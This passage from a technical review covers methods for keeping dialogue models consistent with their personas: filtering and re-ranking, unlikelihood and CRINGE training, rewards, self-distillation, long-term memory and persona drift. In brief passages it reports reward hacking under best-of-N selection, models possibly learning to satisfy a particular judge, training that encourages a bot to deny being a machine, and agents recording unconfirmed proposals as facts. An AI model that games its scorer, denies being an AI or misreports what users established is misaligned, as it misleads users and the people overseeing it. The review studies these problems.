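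| BlenderBot | 42.4% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The imagined listener roughly halved the contradictions, and the true reply came first more often for all three models, rising from 18.8% to 22.5% for BlenderBot. These results use a memory trained to pick helpful distractors. With random distractors, contradictions fell only to 30–34%. The classifier did much better, but its training labels came from the same scheme that defined the contradictions in the test, which gave it an advantage.

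The method can also make the model more consistent with its earlier replies by using them in place of the persona. This reduced BlenderBot's contradictory choices from 42.4% to 26.4%.

Human judges also saw some improvement when TransferTransfo generated its own replies. They rated 250 replies for consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.53 to 0.61. Engagingness went from 2.48 to 2.55 out of 4.

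Emphasizing a persona too strongly can make replies worse, though. In one conversation, a user mentioned being a recovering alcoholic. The ordinary model said it was sorry to hear that, then contradicted its persona by claiming to be a retired athlete. With the imagined listener, the model replied that it worked in a company and was a workaholic, which suited its persona but was tactless. When Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for a character who liked cats and building houses, the model wrote that "construction workers earn 5 cats".

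### Time and false alarms

Checking ten candidates against five persona sentences and 15 earlier replies takes 200 comparisons. A small classifier can make many of these at once, so the delay can be short. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) timed several methods on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot and counted contradictions with a separately trained classifier.

| Method | Replies flagged as contradictory | Seconds per reply |
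|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.0% | 0.195 |
| Re-ranking complete replies | 13.0% | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 12.0% | 7.347 |
| PACER | 8.5% | 7.561 |
| DIRECTOR | 7.9% | 0.190 |

FUDGE and PACER run a classifier on possible next tokens while the model generates a reply, which made them more than 35 times slower here. PACER can be much faster if it checks only some positions. DIRECTOR avoids the delay by training the dialogue model to classify every possible next token in the same pass that predicts the token. The imagined listener needs no classifier, but it computes the next token's probabilities for three personas instead of one.

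False alarms are another drawback, and they made up about three quarters of the DECODE detector's alarms in Nie and colleagues' logs. The harm from replacing a good reply depends on how much worse the next candidate is. The dialogue model ranked that candidate lower, often because it is less relevant to what the user said.

### Filtering in 2025 and 2026

Re-ranking is still common in a more general form called best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ replies and a scoring model picks the best. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists it among the most widely used ways to improve a model's output without retraining, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also calls it widely used. The scoring model is often a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is overall, so consistency may have only a small effect on its choice.

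*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger $N$ makes a good reply more likely to appear, but also makes it easier to find one that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score while true quality falls. The 2026 study of best-of-N found this pattern in three models on maths problems, with accuracy peaking and then declining as $N$ grew. Nie and colleagues' filter did not reach that point, since people still saw fewer contradictions with it than without it.

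Filters aimed only at contradictions have fewer replies to remove when models seldom contradict themselves. For their later collection of model-written contradictions, Sato and colleagues used a detector to select answers that looked contradictory. Even so, only 3% of ChatGPT's clearly labelled answers were contradictory, compared with half of the original BlenderBot's.

Some recent work on personas, such as Lee and colleagues' MoCoRP, instead builds the check into the model or its training. *Score Before You Speak* (2025) trains a model on replies labelled with quality scores from −1 to 1, then asks it for replies that score 1.

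Other researchers still adjust replies as the model generates them. In *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare each token's probability with and without a given persona attribute in the prompt. Their method favours tokens that the attribute makes more likely, and gives more weight to attributes that matter in the current scene. This resembles the imagined listener, but the comparison is with a missing attribute instead of a different persona.

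In a test with Llama 3 on Chinese role-playing dialogues, GPT-4o judged which replies followed the persona better. It chose the method's replies in 39.1% of cases and those from an ordinary persona prompt in 31.3%. These figures don't show how many contradictions the method prevented. Each additional attribute requires another calculation for each token. Liu and colleagues used only the two most important attributes, partly to save time and partly because adding too many made the replies worse.

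## Training a model against contradiction

A filter can't help when every candidate reply is wrong, so some researchers changed the training instead. Ordinary training raises the probability of replies that people wrote and includes no examples of bad replies, so it can't use a collection of known contradictions such as DECODE.

### The unlikelihood loss

The usual loss for a token in a good reply is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This loss falls as $p$ rises. In a contradictory reply, the model should instead raise $1-p$, the probability of writing something else, so the loss becomes $-\ln(1-p)$, called the unlikelihood loss. Researchers first used it to stop language models from repeating themselves. Li and colleagues extended it to contradictions in their 2019 study of the Reddit-pretrained model that rated contradictory sentences as more probable than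 neutral ones.

For a contradictory reply with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ after a conversation $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\bigr)$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha L_{\text{UL}}$, where $L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the usual loss on good replies and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the model gives a bad token a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The penalty is therefore large for bad tokens the model is likely to write and close to zero for those it would rarely write.

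Li and colleagues trained the model on sentence pairs from Dialogue NLI, using entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and about 110,000 contradictory pairs as bad ones. They tested it by giving it the first sentence of each test pair and measuring the probability it assigned to the second.

| Second sentence | Perplexity, before → after | Preferred to a contradiction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
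| Contradictory | 12.5 → 248.9 | – |
| Neutral | 36.7 → 39.4 | 18% → 78% |
| Entailed, from the same dialogue | 8.5 → 9.1 | 72% → 96% |
| Entailed, matched only by its triple | 17.5 → 26.6 | 41% → 85% |

The rise in perplexity on contradictory sentences means that the typical probability per token fell by a factor of about 20, which makes a ten-token sentence about ten trillion times less likely. Perplexity on ordinary ConvAI2 chats rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, so the model had not become much worse at conversation.

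The effect was weaker with a full conversation as context. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model still ranked a contradiction above a neutral reply in 30% of cases.

This experiment tested the model only on sentences from Dialogue NLI, which the researchers built the same way as the sentences they had penalised in training. It did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own replies. A model could learn to avoid the penalised patterns and still contradict itself in other ways. Li and colleagues had people judge generated text in their experiments on repetition and overused words, but not in this one.

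### When only one word is wrong

The unlikelihood loss penalises every token in a contradictory reply, although often only one of them is wrong. Suppose a persona includes "I have two dogs" and the contradictory reply is "I have three dogs". The model gives "three" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "dogs" a probability of 0.9, since little else would fit. The loss is 0.22 for "three" and 2.30 for "dogs", so "dogs" is penalised about ten times as much as "three", even though "three" causes the contradiction.

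Training can also lower the probability of correct words that come before the mistake. "Have" appears in both the good reply and the bad one. If it appears equally often in each during training, the combined loss on that word is $-\ln p - \alpha\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, training pulls the probability of "have" towards 0.5, even if it is nearly always the right word.

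One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that this happens in practice. The first speaker had worked in real estate for 12 years, and the contradictory sentence was almost identical except that it said fifteen. Training raised the contradictory sentence's perplexity from 3.1 to 17.6. The sentence has 17 words, so if only "fifteen" had become less likely, its probability would have had to fall by a factor of more than six trillion. The loss provides almost no incentive to lower a token's probability that far, so the probabilities of other words probably fell as well.

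Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that penalising contradictions token by token can make replies incoherent. They also object that the method does not favour replies that express the persona over neutral ones. Shuster and colleagues tried to prevent mistaken identity by penalising only the tokens that a classifier identified as wrong, but this failed.

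### A classifier inside the model

DIRECTOR, by Arora and colleagues, keeps the penalty separate from the model's ordinary predictions. The network has two output layers. One gives each possible next token $x_t$ its usual probability, and the other estimates the probability that the token belongs to an acceptable reply. The model multiplies them:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(\text{good} \mid x_t)^{\gamma}$$

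Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\gamma$ controls the classifier's influence. Suppose the only options are "three", with an ordinary probability of 0.6, and "two", with 0.4. If the classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the model writes "two" 86% of the time.

The training data still labels every token in a contradictory reply as bad. But if "have" appears equally often in good and bad replies, the classifier should learn to give it about 0.5. If the alternatives to "have" also get 0.5, multiplying by these scores doesn't change their relative probabilities. Arora and colleagues tested a version that trained the classifier to give 0.5 to tokens without a label. This version reduced the share of replies flagged as contradictory from 7.9% to 5.8%.

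Some of DIRECTOR's replies still made little sense. In one conversation, a speaker said they used to know someone who had become a famous singer, and called her manipulative. When the speaker was asked who she was, the reply DIRECTOR generated for them said they didn't remember her name but knew she used to be in a band. The basic model's reply also said they didn't know her name.

### Comparing a bad token with a likely alternative

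Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed a method that needs no extra output layer. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a bad token without specifying which tokens should replace it. The CRINGE loss picks a replacement by sampling from the model's most probable next tokens, leaving out the bad one. If the model's raw scores are $s^-$ for the bad token and $s^+$ for the replacement, the loss is

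$$L_{\text{CRINGE}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right) = \ln\left(1 + \frac{p^-}{p^+}\right)$$

where $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the corresponding probabilities. If both tokens have a probability of 0.02, the CRINGE loss is ln 2, or 0.69, while the unlikelihood loss on the bad token is only 0.02. CRINGE keeps lowering a bad token until it is well below its likely alternatives, whereas unlikelihood nearly stops once its probability is small.

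The method assumes that the model can already produce reasonable replacements, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. If the model's most probable alternative to "three dogs" is "four dogs", training may replace one contradiction with another. The loss also penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless words.

After the first round of training, Adolphs and colleagues had the model write new replies to the training conversations. A classifier labelled each reply as good or bad, and the researchers trained the model again with these examples added. This exposes the model to contradictions it actually writes, which may differ from those that people invent.

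They compared these methods on DECODE conversations, using the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. The last column shows how closely the words of a model's replies on ConvAI2 match those of human replies, to check that the model can still hold an ordinary conversation.

| Training | Replies flagged as contradictory | Word overlap with human replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 7.7% | 18.0 |
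| DIRECTOR | 5.3% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 4.7% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 3.5% | 18.4 |

This experiment fills part of the gap in Li and colleagues' study, because the model wrote its own replies and unlikelihood training still reduced the count of contradictions. However, the count came from a classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained on DECODE. The methods in the table learned from the same dataset, so they may have learned to avoid only the contradictions that this kind of classifier detects. This is a serious concern because Sato and colleagues later found that their own DECODE-trained detector did poorly on replies written by models.

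Adolphs and colleagues also trained models to avoid toxic replies, using the same classifier to label the training replies and score the results. CRINGE still did well when they checked the results with an unrelated toxicity detector, but they describe no similar check for contradictions. Similarly, Arora and colleagues asked people to judge whether replies were safe, but not whether they were contradictory.

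### Rewarding consistent replies

The methods so far need examples of bad replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a reward function scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used an NLI classifier for part of the reward. It compares the reply with every persona sentence and gives

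$$R_2 = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

where $E_i$ is the classifier's confidence that the reply agrees with sentence $i$, and $C_j$ its confidence that the reply contradicts sentence $j$. Another classifier estimates the probability $R_1$ that a person wrote the reply. The full reward is $0.4R_1 + 0.6R_2$.

A natural-sounding reply that contradicts the persona, with $R_1 = 0.9$, a highest $E$ of 0.05 and a highest $C$ of 0.95, gets a reward of 0.36 − 0.54 = −0.18. A slightly awkward reply with $R_1 = 0.6$, $E = 0.8$ and $C = 0.1$ gets 0.24 + 0.42 = 0.66.

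The reward applies to a complete reply, but the model needs to learn which word was wrong. Song and colleagues therefore had the model complete each unfinished reply in five ways and averaged the rewards. "I have" can lead to a consistent or a contradictory reply, so it gets a middling value, while "I have three" leads mostly to contradictions and gets a low one. This targets the penalty more accurately than penalising every word equally, but each reply takes much more computation.

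The model trained first on two million exchanges from film subtitles, not forum conversations, and then on PersonaChat. A separate NLI classifier measured how often the model's replies contradicted or agreed with the persona.

| Training | Contradicts the persona | Agrees with the persona | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1% | 13.2% | 34.5 |
| Consistency reward only | 7.2% | 17.1% | 41.3 |
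| Consistency and naturalness rewards | 5.6% | 19.1% | 29.9 |

With only the consistency reward, the model contradicted its persona less often but became less fluent and more repetitive. Adding the naturalness reward more than offset the loss of fluency and the added repetition.

One classifier supplied the rewards and a different one did the scoring, which makes this evidence stronger than the DECODE results. But both classifiers learned from Dialogue NLI and could share its errors. Song and colleagues also had human judges compare the models' consistency and found no statistically significant difference, because most of the sampled replies had nothing to do with the persona. A study would need about 300 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12.1% to 5.6%.

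People found the scoring classifier's labels reasonably accurate. Five judges also rated the overall quality of 100 replies from each model, from 0 to 2. The trained model averaged 1.20, compared with 1.07 for a similar model without reinforcement learning and 1.12 for the best of the other models.

### Learning from a fixed set of rewarded replies

Generating new replies throughout training takes a lot of computation, and a flawed reward can teach the model to write nonsense. Shea and Yu avoided both problems with offline reinforcement learning, which trains on existing replies with fixed rewards. They matched sentences in Dialogue NLI with the PersonaChat conversations they came from, which gave about 42,000 replies. They assigned a reward of 1 to replies that expressed the persona and −1 to replies that contradicted it, and left out neutral replies. Since people had written all the replies,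 the model never learned from garbled text.

The training changes the model in proportion to $w\, r\, \nabla \ln p$, where $r$ is the reward, $\nabla \ln p$ is the direction that makes the reply more likely, and $w$ is a weight. The weight is needed because the replies did not come from the model itself. Shea and Yu compared two choices:

- GOLD, an existing method, sets $w$ to the model's own probability $p$ for every example.
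- VaRMI, their new method, uses $w = 1$ for good replies and $w = p$ for bad ones. It assumes that the model has already learned to write good replies, so they need no correction.

Shea and Yu criticise unlikelihood training for penalising individual tokens, but their own method also penalises harmless words, because every token in a bad reply shares the reply's reward of −1. Their penalty is weaker on likely tokens, however. If the weights apply to each token, unlikelihood training with $\alpha = 1$ pushes down a token with probability 0.9 ten times as hard as their method does, while the two penalties are nearly equal for a token with probability 0.1.

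Training with GOLD or VaRMI made the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, which had already learned from PersonaChat, less likely to rank a contradictory reply first. On Welleck and colleagues' 542 prepared lists of replies, the rate fell from 30.6% to 19.9% with GOLD and 20.3% with VaRMI. With Song and colleagues' method, it was 31.2%. That method's earlier success with a small model trained on subtitles therefore did not carry over to this larger chatbot, at least on this test. With a re-ranking classifier, the original BlenderBot chose a contradiction only 6.0% of the time on the same lists, so filtering may work better than training here, although the models were different.

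Ninety people then chatted with the models, 30 with each version, for at least seven turns. They saw the persona only afterwards, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the bot had represented it and how good the conversation was.

| Model | Represents its persona | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

GOLD improved the persona ratings but made the conversations worse. Several users complained that the bot ignored what they said and talked about its persona instead. VaRMI's improvements were statistically significant only after Shea and Yu adjusted for how generous each rater was. Raters scored how well the bot represented its persona rather than how often it contradicted itself, so a bot could earn a higher score just by mentioning its persona more.

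In the conversations, the original model did contradict itself. Playing a musician whose father was a police officer, it said it played guitar and piano but was "not very good". When questioned, it called itself a professional musician, then said it had never learned an instrument because its parents were police officers. The VaRMI version, playing a similar character, said it played guitar, piano and drums and composed music.

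Shea and Yu warn that this kind of training also encourages a model to deny that it is a machine, so they told all participants beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot.

### Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

Recent work applies reinforcement learning to general language models that play a character over many turns. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted simulated people for training other AI systems, such as tutors and counselling chatbots. Without further training, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few turns, and a simulated student might adopt whatever learning style suited the teacher.

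They trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a patient, a student and an ordinary chat partner. After each reply $r_t$, a larger Llama model judged whether it was consistent with the character description $P$. The average over a conversation of $T$ replies is

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 for a consistent reply and 0 otherwise. The judge's verdicts served as the rewards. The model received the whole conversation so far before each reply, so it could learn to return to its character after many turns. The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much the model changes at each step.

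The consistency score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. These must be relative gains, since the chat partner started at about 0.62 out of 1. A relative gain of 58.5% would bring its score to about 0.98. PPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning and a method that learned from a fixed set of good and bad examples.

The same type of judge produced both the reward and the main result, so the model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. In a separate study, the judge agreed with people about consistency with the character description in 75% of cases for the chat partner and 88–90% for the patient and student. People agreed with each other only 71–75% of the time. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of conversations from the trained models also showed an improvement, but the sample was only ten conversations.

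Perfect consistency may also be the wrong goal for some characters. A real patient can start to feel better during therapy, and a student can discover a new way to learn. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise such changes even when the conversation justifies them.

### Teaching a model with its own fuller description

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy self-distillation, without a reward or a collection of contradictions. The method gives two copies of a model different descriptions of the same character. The teacher copy receives a full profile of about 2,000 tokens. The student copy receives a summary of about 100 tokens and is trained to reply as if it had the full profile. The teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's.

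For example, Sherlock Holmes's full profile says he is deliberately ignorant of astronomy, but the summary does not mention this. If a user asks about the planets, the student might begin a lecture. At each position in the student's reply, the teacher calculates how probable every possible next token would be given the full profile, without writing a reply of its own. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means the student learns from conversations it has written itself, including its mistakes.

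This avoids much of the trouble with penalising whole replies. If the teacher and student give the same probabilities at a position, the loss there is zero, so harmless words receive no penalty. The loss is large only where the fuller profile changes what the character would say.

Xu and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position $k$, the loss is

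$$L = \sum_k \left[(1-a_k)\, D(S_k \,\|\, T_k) + a_k\, D(T_k \,\|\, S_k)\right]$$

When the teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the weight $a_k$ is close to 0, and the loss mainly discourages the student from choosing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. This suits facts and catchphrases. When the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, $a_k$ is close to 1, and the loss mainly encourages the student to give some probability to all of them, which keeps greetings and small talk varied.

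They trained Qwen2.5 7B on characters from books and compared it with models trained by other methods, including their own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Every model received only the short summary when tested.

| Training | CharacterBench (1–5) | CharacterEval, persona consistency (1–5) | SocialBench, knowledge and style of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.90 | 59.4% |
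| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 3.47 | 65.5% |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 3.49 | 67.6% |

OSPD also stayed more consistent with the character profile in long conversations. Between 10 and 60 turns, its consistency score fell from 88.2 to 83.0, compared with a fall from 86.0 to 74.0 for reinforcement learning and from 82.0 to 60.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training with OSPD took 18.6 hours, about half as long as reinforcement learning but more than four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

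During training, the language model GPT-5.1 rejected about 28% of the student's practice conversations for being out of character. It also graded the CharacterEval replies. Without this filter, OSPD's score fell only to 3.47 on CharacterBench and 3.40 on CharacterEval, still far above ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the gain can't come from the filter. But the unfiltered version scored below reinforcement learning on CharacterEval, and Xu and colleagues ran each main comparison only once, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better.

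SocialBench scores models by the accuracy of their answers, so its results help show whether the gains depend on a judge's preferences. Both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on it by at least six percentage points, which is some of the best evidence that training for consistency improves more than a judge's opinion of the model. But this evidence mostly concerns knowledge and style, and a model could know more about Sherlock Holmes and still contradict its own earlier remarks.

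The teacher also makes mistakes. Before training, GPT-5.1 rated the model's consistency at 76.2 out of 100 with the full profile and 58.1 with only the summary, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would still make many of the same mistakes. The method also needs a detailed profile to learn from, which a character described in five short sentences doesn't have. Even after training, the model performed only 86% as well with the summary as with the full profile, so a developer who has the full profile should probably still include it in the prompt.

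## Keeping a character through a long conversation

A chatbot can lose its character over a long conversation in three ways. The software may cut an earlier statement from the model's input. The statement may remain in the input but have too little effect on the reply. Or the model may gradually stop behaving like its assigned character, perhaps without getting any fact wrong. These problems need different remedies, and a long chat can have all three at once.

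### Why a longer input is not enough

BlenderBot's input held only 128 tokens, or about seven turns, so its own earlier statements quickly dropped out. Roller and colleagues point out that the model also kept nothing from earlier conversations with the same person.

*Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) introduced Multi-Session Chat, a dataset of longer conversations. Crowdworkers continued PersonaChat conversations as if hours or days had passed, for up to five sessions. Because different workers sometimes played the same character in later sessions, other workers wrote short summaries of what each character had revealed. The conversations averaged about 1,600 tokens, and BlenderBot's input could hold only 8% of that.

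The researchers fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on these conversations with inputs of different lengths. Increasing the input from 128 to 1,024 tokens lowered its perplexity in the fifth session only from 9.27 to 9.16. The full history did not fit in even the longer input for 80% of fourth-session replies. The summaries always fitted, but they improved predictions only slightly more.

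History mattered much more for the first message of a session, when people tend to bring up what they already know about each other. Perplexity on fifth-session openings fell from 10.46 with no history to 7.94 with the earlier dialogue and 7.77 with the summaries.

A model can also fail to use a statement that is still in its input. Roller and colleagues suggest that the bot that asked about pets after hearing about the user's dog failed to link the two logically, if the remark was still in its input. Similarly, extending BlenderBot's input to 1,024 tokens did not reduce mistaken identity in Shuster and colleagues' fantasy game.

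### A memory of earlier statements

Xu, Szlam and Weston also gave the model a memory. After each turn, a second model either writes a sentence summarising any new fact about a speaker or marks the turn as containing nothing to store. Before each reply, a retrieval program scores the stored summaries for relevance to the current conversation and passes the highest-scoring ones to the dialogue model. The dialogue model can therefore use a fact from many sessions ago without processing everything said since.

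Crowdworkers talked with each version as if in a fifth session and marked which replies referred to topics from earlier sessions. Three of the versions had a memory, and they differed in how they retrieved and combined the summaries.

| Model | Refers to its own earlier topics | Refers to its partner's earlier topics | Overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 19.9% | 14.5% | 3.14 |
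| Fine-tuned, 128 tokens | 15.8% | 21.8% | 3.29 |
| Fine-tuned, 1,024 tokens | 15.0% | 22.5% | 3.47 |
| Fine-tuned, with memory | 19.6–24.2% | 26.4–33.8% | 3.62–3.68 |

The memory clearly made the model better at bringing up what its partner had said, but had little effect on how often it brought up its own earlier topics. People liked the versions with memory more, perhaps because they seemed more attentive. But the workers did not mark contradictions, so a bot could have earned a high rating by asking about the user's dog while contradicting what it had said about its own home.

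PLATO-LTM, a Chinese system from Baidu, keeps separate stores of facts about the user and the chatbot. Xu, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory*, describe how it works:

1. A program splits each message into clauses, and a classifier picks out those that reveal something about the speaker.
2. The system compares each selected clause with the facts already in that speaker's store. If the vectors for two sentences have a cosine similarity above 0.95, the new sentence replaces the old one. Otherwise the system adds it.
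3. Before a reply, the system retrieves up to five relevant facts from each store.
4. The dialogue model receives these facts with labels showing which speaker they describe.

A fact can get lost at several of these steps. In tests, the classifier found 87% of the clauses about a speaker, and the retriever included 83% of the relevant facts in its top five. If the two kinds of error are independent, a stated fact reaches the dialogue model about 72% of the time when it is needed. All the retrieved facts about the chatbot must also fit into 52 tokens.

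Four versions of the system each chatted with a simulated user in ten series of four sessions, with 16 rounds per session. Human judges then rated the replies from 0 to 2.

| Version | Consistent with the personas | Coherent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-2, without fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Fine-tuned on persona conversations | 0.40 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| Fine-tuned, storing every utterance | 0.49 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
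| PLATO-LTM | 0.87 | 1.67 | 1.54 |

Storing every utterance helped only a little, whereas storing selected facts more than doubled the fine-tuned model's consistency score. Most replies probably weren't contradictory, despite the low scores. Judges in Bao and colleagues' study found only 1.6% of replies from a smaller Chinese PLATO-2 inconsistent. The judges here may have given no points to replies that didn't use a persona, in which case the table partly measures how often each version mentioned a known fact. The score also combines both speakers' personas, so it doesn't show how well the chatbot kept to its own.

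### When "I moved to Leeds" should change the record

PLATO-LTM replaces a stored sentence only when a new one is similar enough to count as a duplicate. If a user says "I live in York" and later says "I moved to Leeds," the system would probably keep both sentences because their wording is so different. It could then retrieve either home, or both. Lowering the similarity threshold would create a different problem, because "I have a cat" could then replace the almost identically worded "I have a dog," even though both can be true.

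Updating the memory therefore requires working out how the meanings of two sentences are related. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) introduced a method for removing facts when new ones make them invalid or redundant. People found the resulting chatbot more engaging and more human than one whose memory never changed, especially in later sessions. *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems* (2023) criticizes this method for comparing pairs of sentences, which makes it slower as the memory grows. It instead trains BlenderBot 3 to manage the memory as one of its tasks.

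*Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) prompts a language model to choose one of four labels for a new sentence. If the memory contains "I live in York", then "I moved to Leeds" would get REPLACE, which deletes the old sentence. An unrelated fact gets APPEND, and a sentence that adds nothing gets PASS. DELETE removes both the old and new sentences, which would suit "I have a cold" followed by "My cold is gone".

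If a chatbot deletes a user's old home from its memory, it can no longer answer "Where did I live before?" *MINDSET* (2026) gives the example of a user who moves from Delhi to Mumbai. The chatbot should use Mumbai to answer questions about the present and Delhi to answer questions about the past. *PreCoMem* (2026) distinguishes an update, where the old fact used to be true, from a correction, where it was always wrong. The system archives the old fact after an update and gives it less weight after a correction.

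The same few words can therefore call for different treatment, depending on how someone says them and who is speaking:

| New statement | Speaker | What the memory should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I moved to Leeds." | User | Make Leeds the current home and York a past one |
| "I stay in York when I visit my parents." | User | Add the fact without changing the current home |
| "I might move to Leeds." | User | Leave the current home as York |
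| "I moved to Leeds too!" | Chatbot | Record it, if at all, as an invented claim |

Storing what the chatbot says about itself needs the most care. If a user mentions moving to Leeds, the chatbot could claim to have moved there too, just as BlenderBot copied users' pets and tastes. PLATO-LTM's classifier would probably store the claim, because it checks whether a clause describes the speaker, not whether it is true. The chatbot might then mention its life in Leeds for months.

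If users know that a character is fictional, a developer could reasonably adopt an invented detail after checking that it fits the rest of the character's life. If an assistant speaks as itself, its memory should keep an invented claim only so that the assistant can correct it. In both cases, each memory entry needs a record of who said it and whether anyone has confirmed it.

Recent systems often lose track of what the user has confirmed or revised. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. When the user had revised something, Hermes also kept the outdated value in 27–47% of cases.

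### Deciding whether to revise a persona

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, trained a model to decide whether each new remark justifies changing its record of a user. Their system, CORE, divides the record into slots, such as one for the user's home, and chooses one of three actions for each slot:

- COMMIT revises the record when the evidence is clear.
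- DEFER leaves the record alone when the remark is relevant but unsettled, as in "I might move to Leeds".
- IGNORE leaves the record alone when the remark is irrelevant or plainly temporary.

The record holds probabilities instead of a single answer. If $b_{t-1}(v)$ is the probability of value $v$ before the remark and $\Delta(v)$ is a score for how strongly the remark supports it, the new probability is

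$$b_t(v) \propto b_{t-1}(v)\, e^{\,g\,\Delta(v)}$$

The factor $g$ is between 0 and 1. If the system chooses COMMIT, $g$ depends on how relevant and clear the remark is, how much it conflicts with the record, and how certain the record was. Otherwise $g$ is 0. Suppose the record gives York 0.9 and Leeds 0.1, and the remark scores 3 for Leeds and 0 for York. With $g = 1$, the probability of Leeds rises to 0.69. With $g = 0.5$, it rises only to 0.33, so York remains the more likely home.

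The researchers built a benchmark called PERSIST to test the system. Each conversation first establishes a user's preferences, then introduces vague or passing remarks, and finally pressures the model to abandon what it has learned, for example by appealing to authority or urgency. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the established preferences under pressure, compared with 71.9 for the best competing method built on the same small Llama model. Removing the three-way decision raised the share of unjustified revisions from 11.3% to 22.9%.

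The system accepted clear and lasting changes immediately and waited for confirmation before accepting tentative ones. Under pressure, it accepted unsupported claims 20.9% of the time if it had not yet learned anything about the user, compared with 11.6% once it had an established record.

The tests cover records about users, and a chatbot's record of its own character may be harder to maintain. A user who says they have moved house is usually the best authority on that, but if the chatbot says it has moved, the same model that reads the record may have made a mistake.

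### Measuring persona drift

Persona drift is a gradual departure from an assigned character as a conversation grows longer. It differs from factual self-contradiction. A chatbot playing a gruff retired sailor from York might become cheerful and start offering numbered lists of advice without contradicting any fact. It could also stay gruff but later say that it comes from Hull, which is a self-contradiction. A contradiction detector could catch the change of home town but would probably miss the change of manner.

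Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift with probe questions. They had two copies of a model, each with its own instruction, talk to each other for eight rounds. Then they went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a fixed question, and scored that copy's answer. The probe and its answer were never part of the main conversation, so they couldn't influence later rounds.

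The researchers wrote 100 instructions, some of which assigned a character, while others concerned facts to memorise, languages or the format of answers. For the instruction "Always reply in French", for example, the probe asked what the model would do as a tourist in London, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

In 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B chat model drifted significantly from its own instruction within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages. This early result comes from a model that is no longer current, and only some of the instructions were about character.

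Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the model was giving less attention to its instruction. When a language model computes the next token, each of its attention heads spreads weights that add up to one over all the earlier tokens. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, the share that goes to an instruction of $n$ tokens is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

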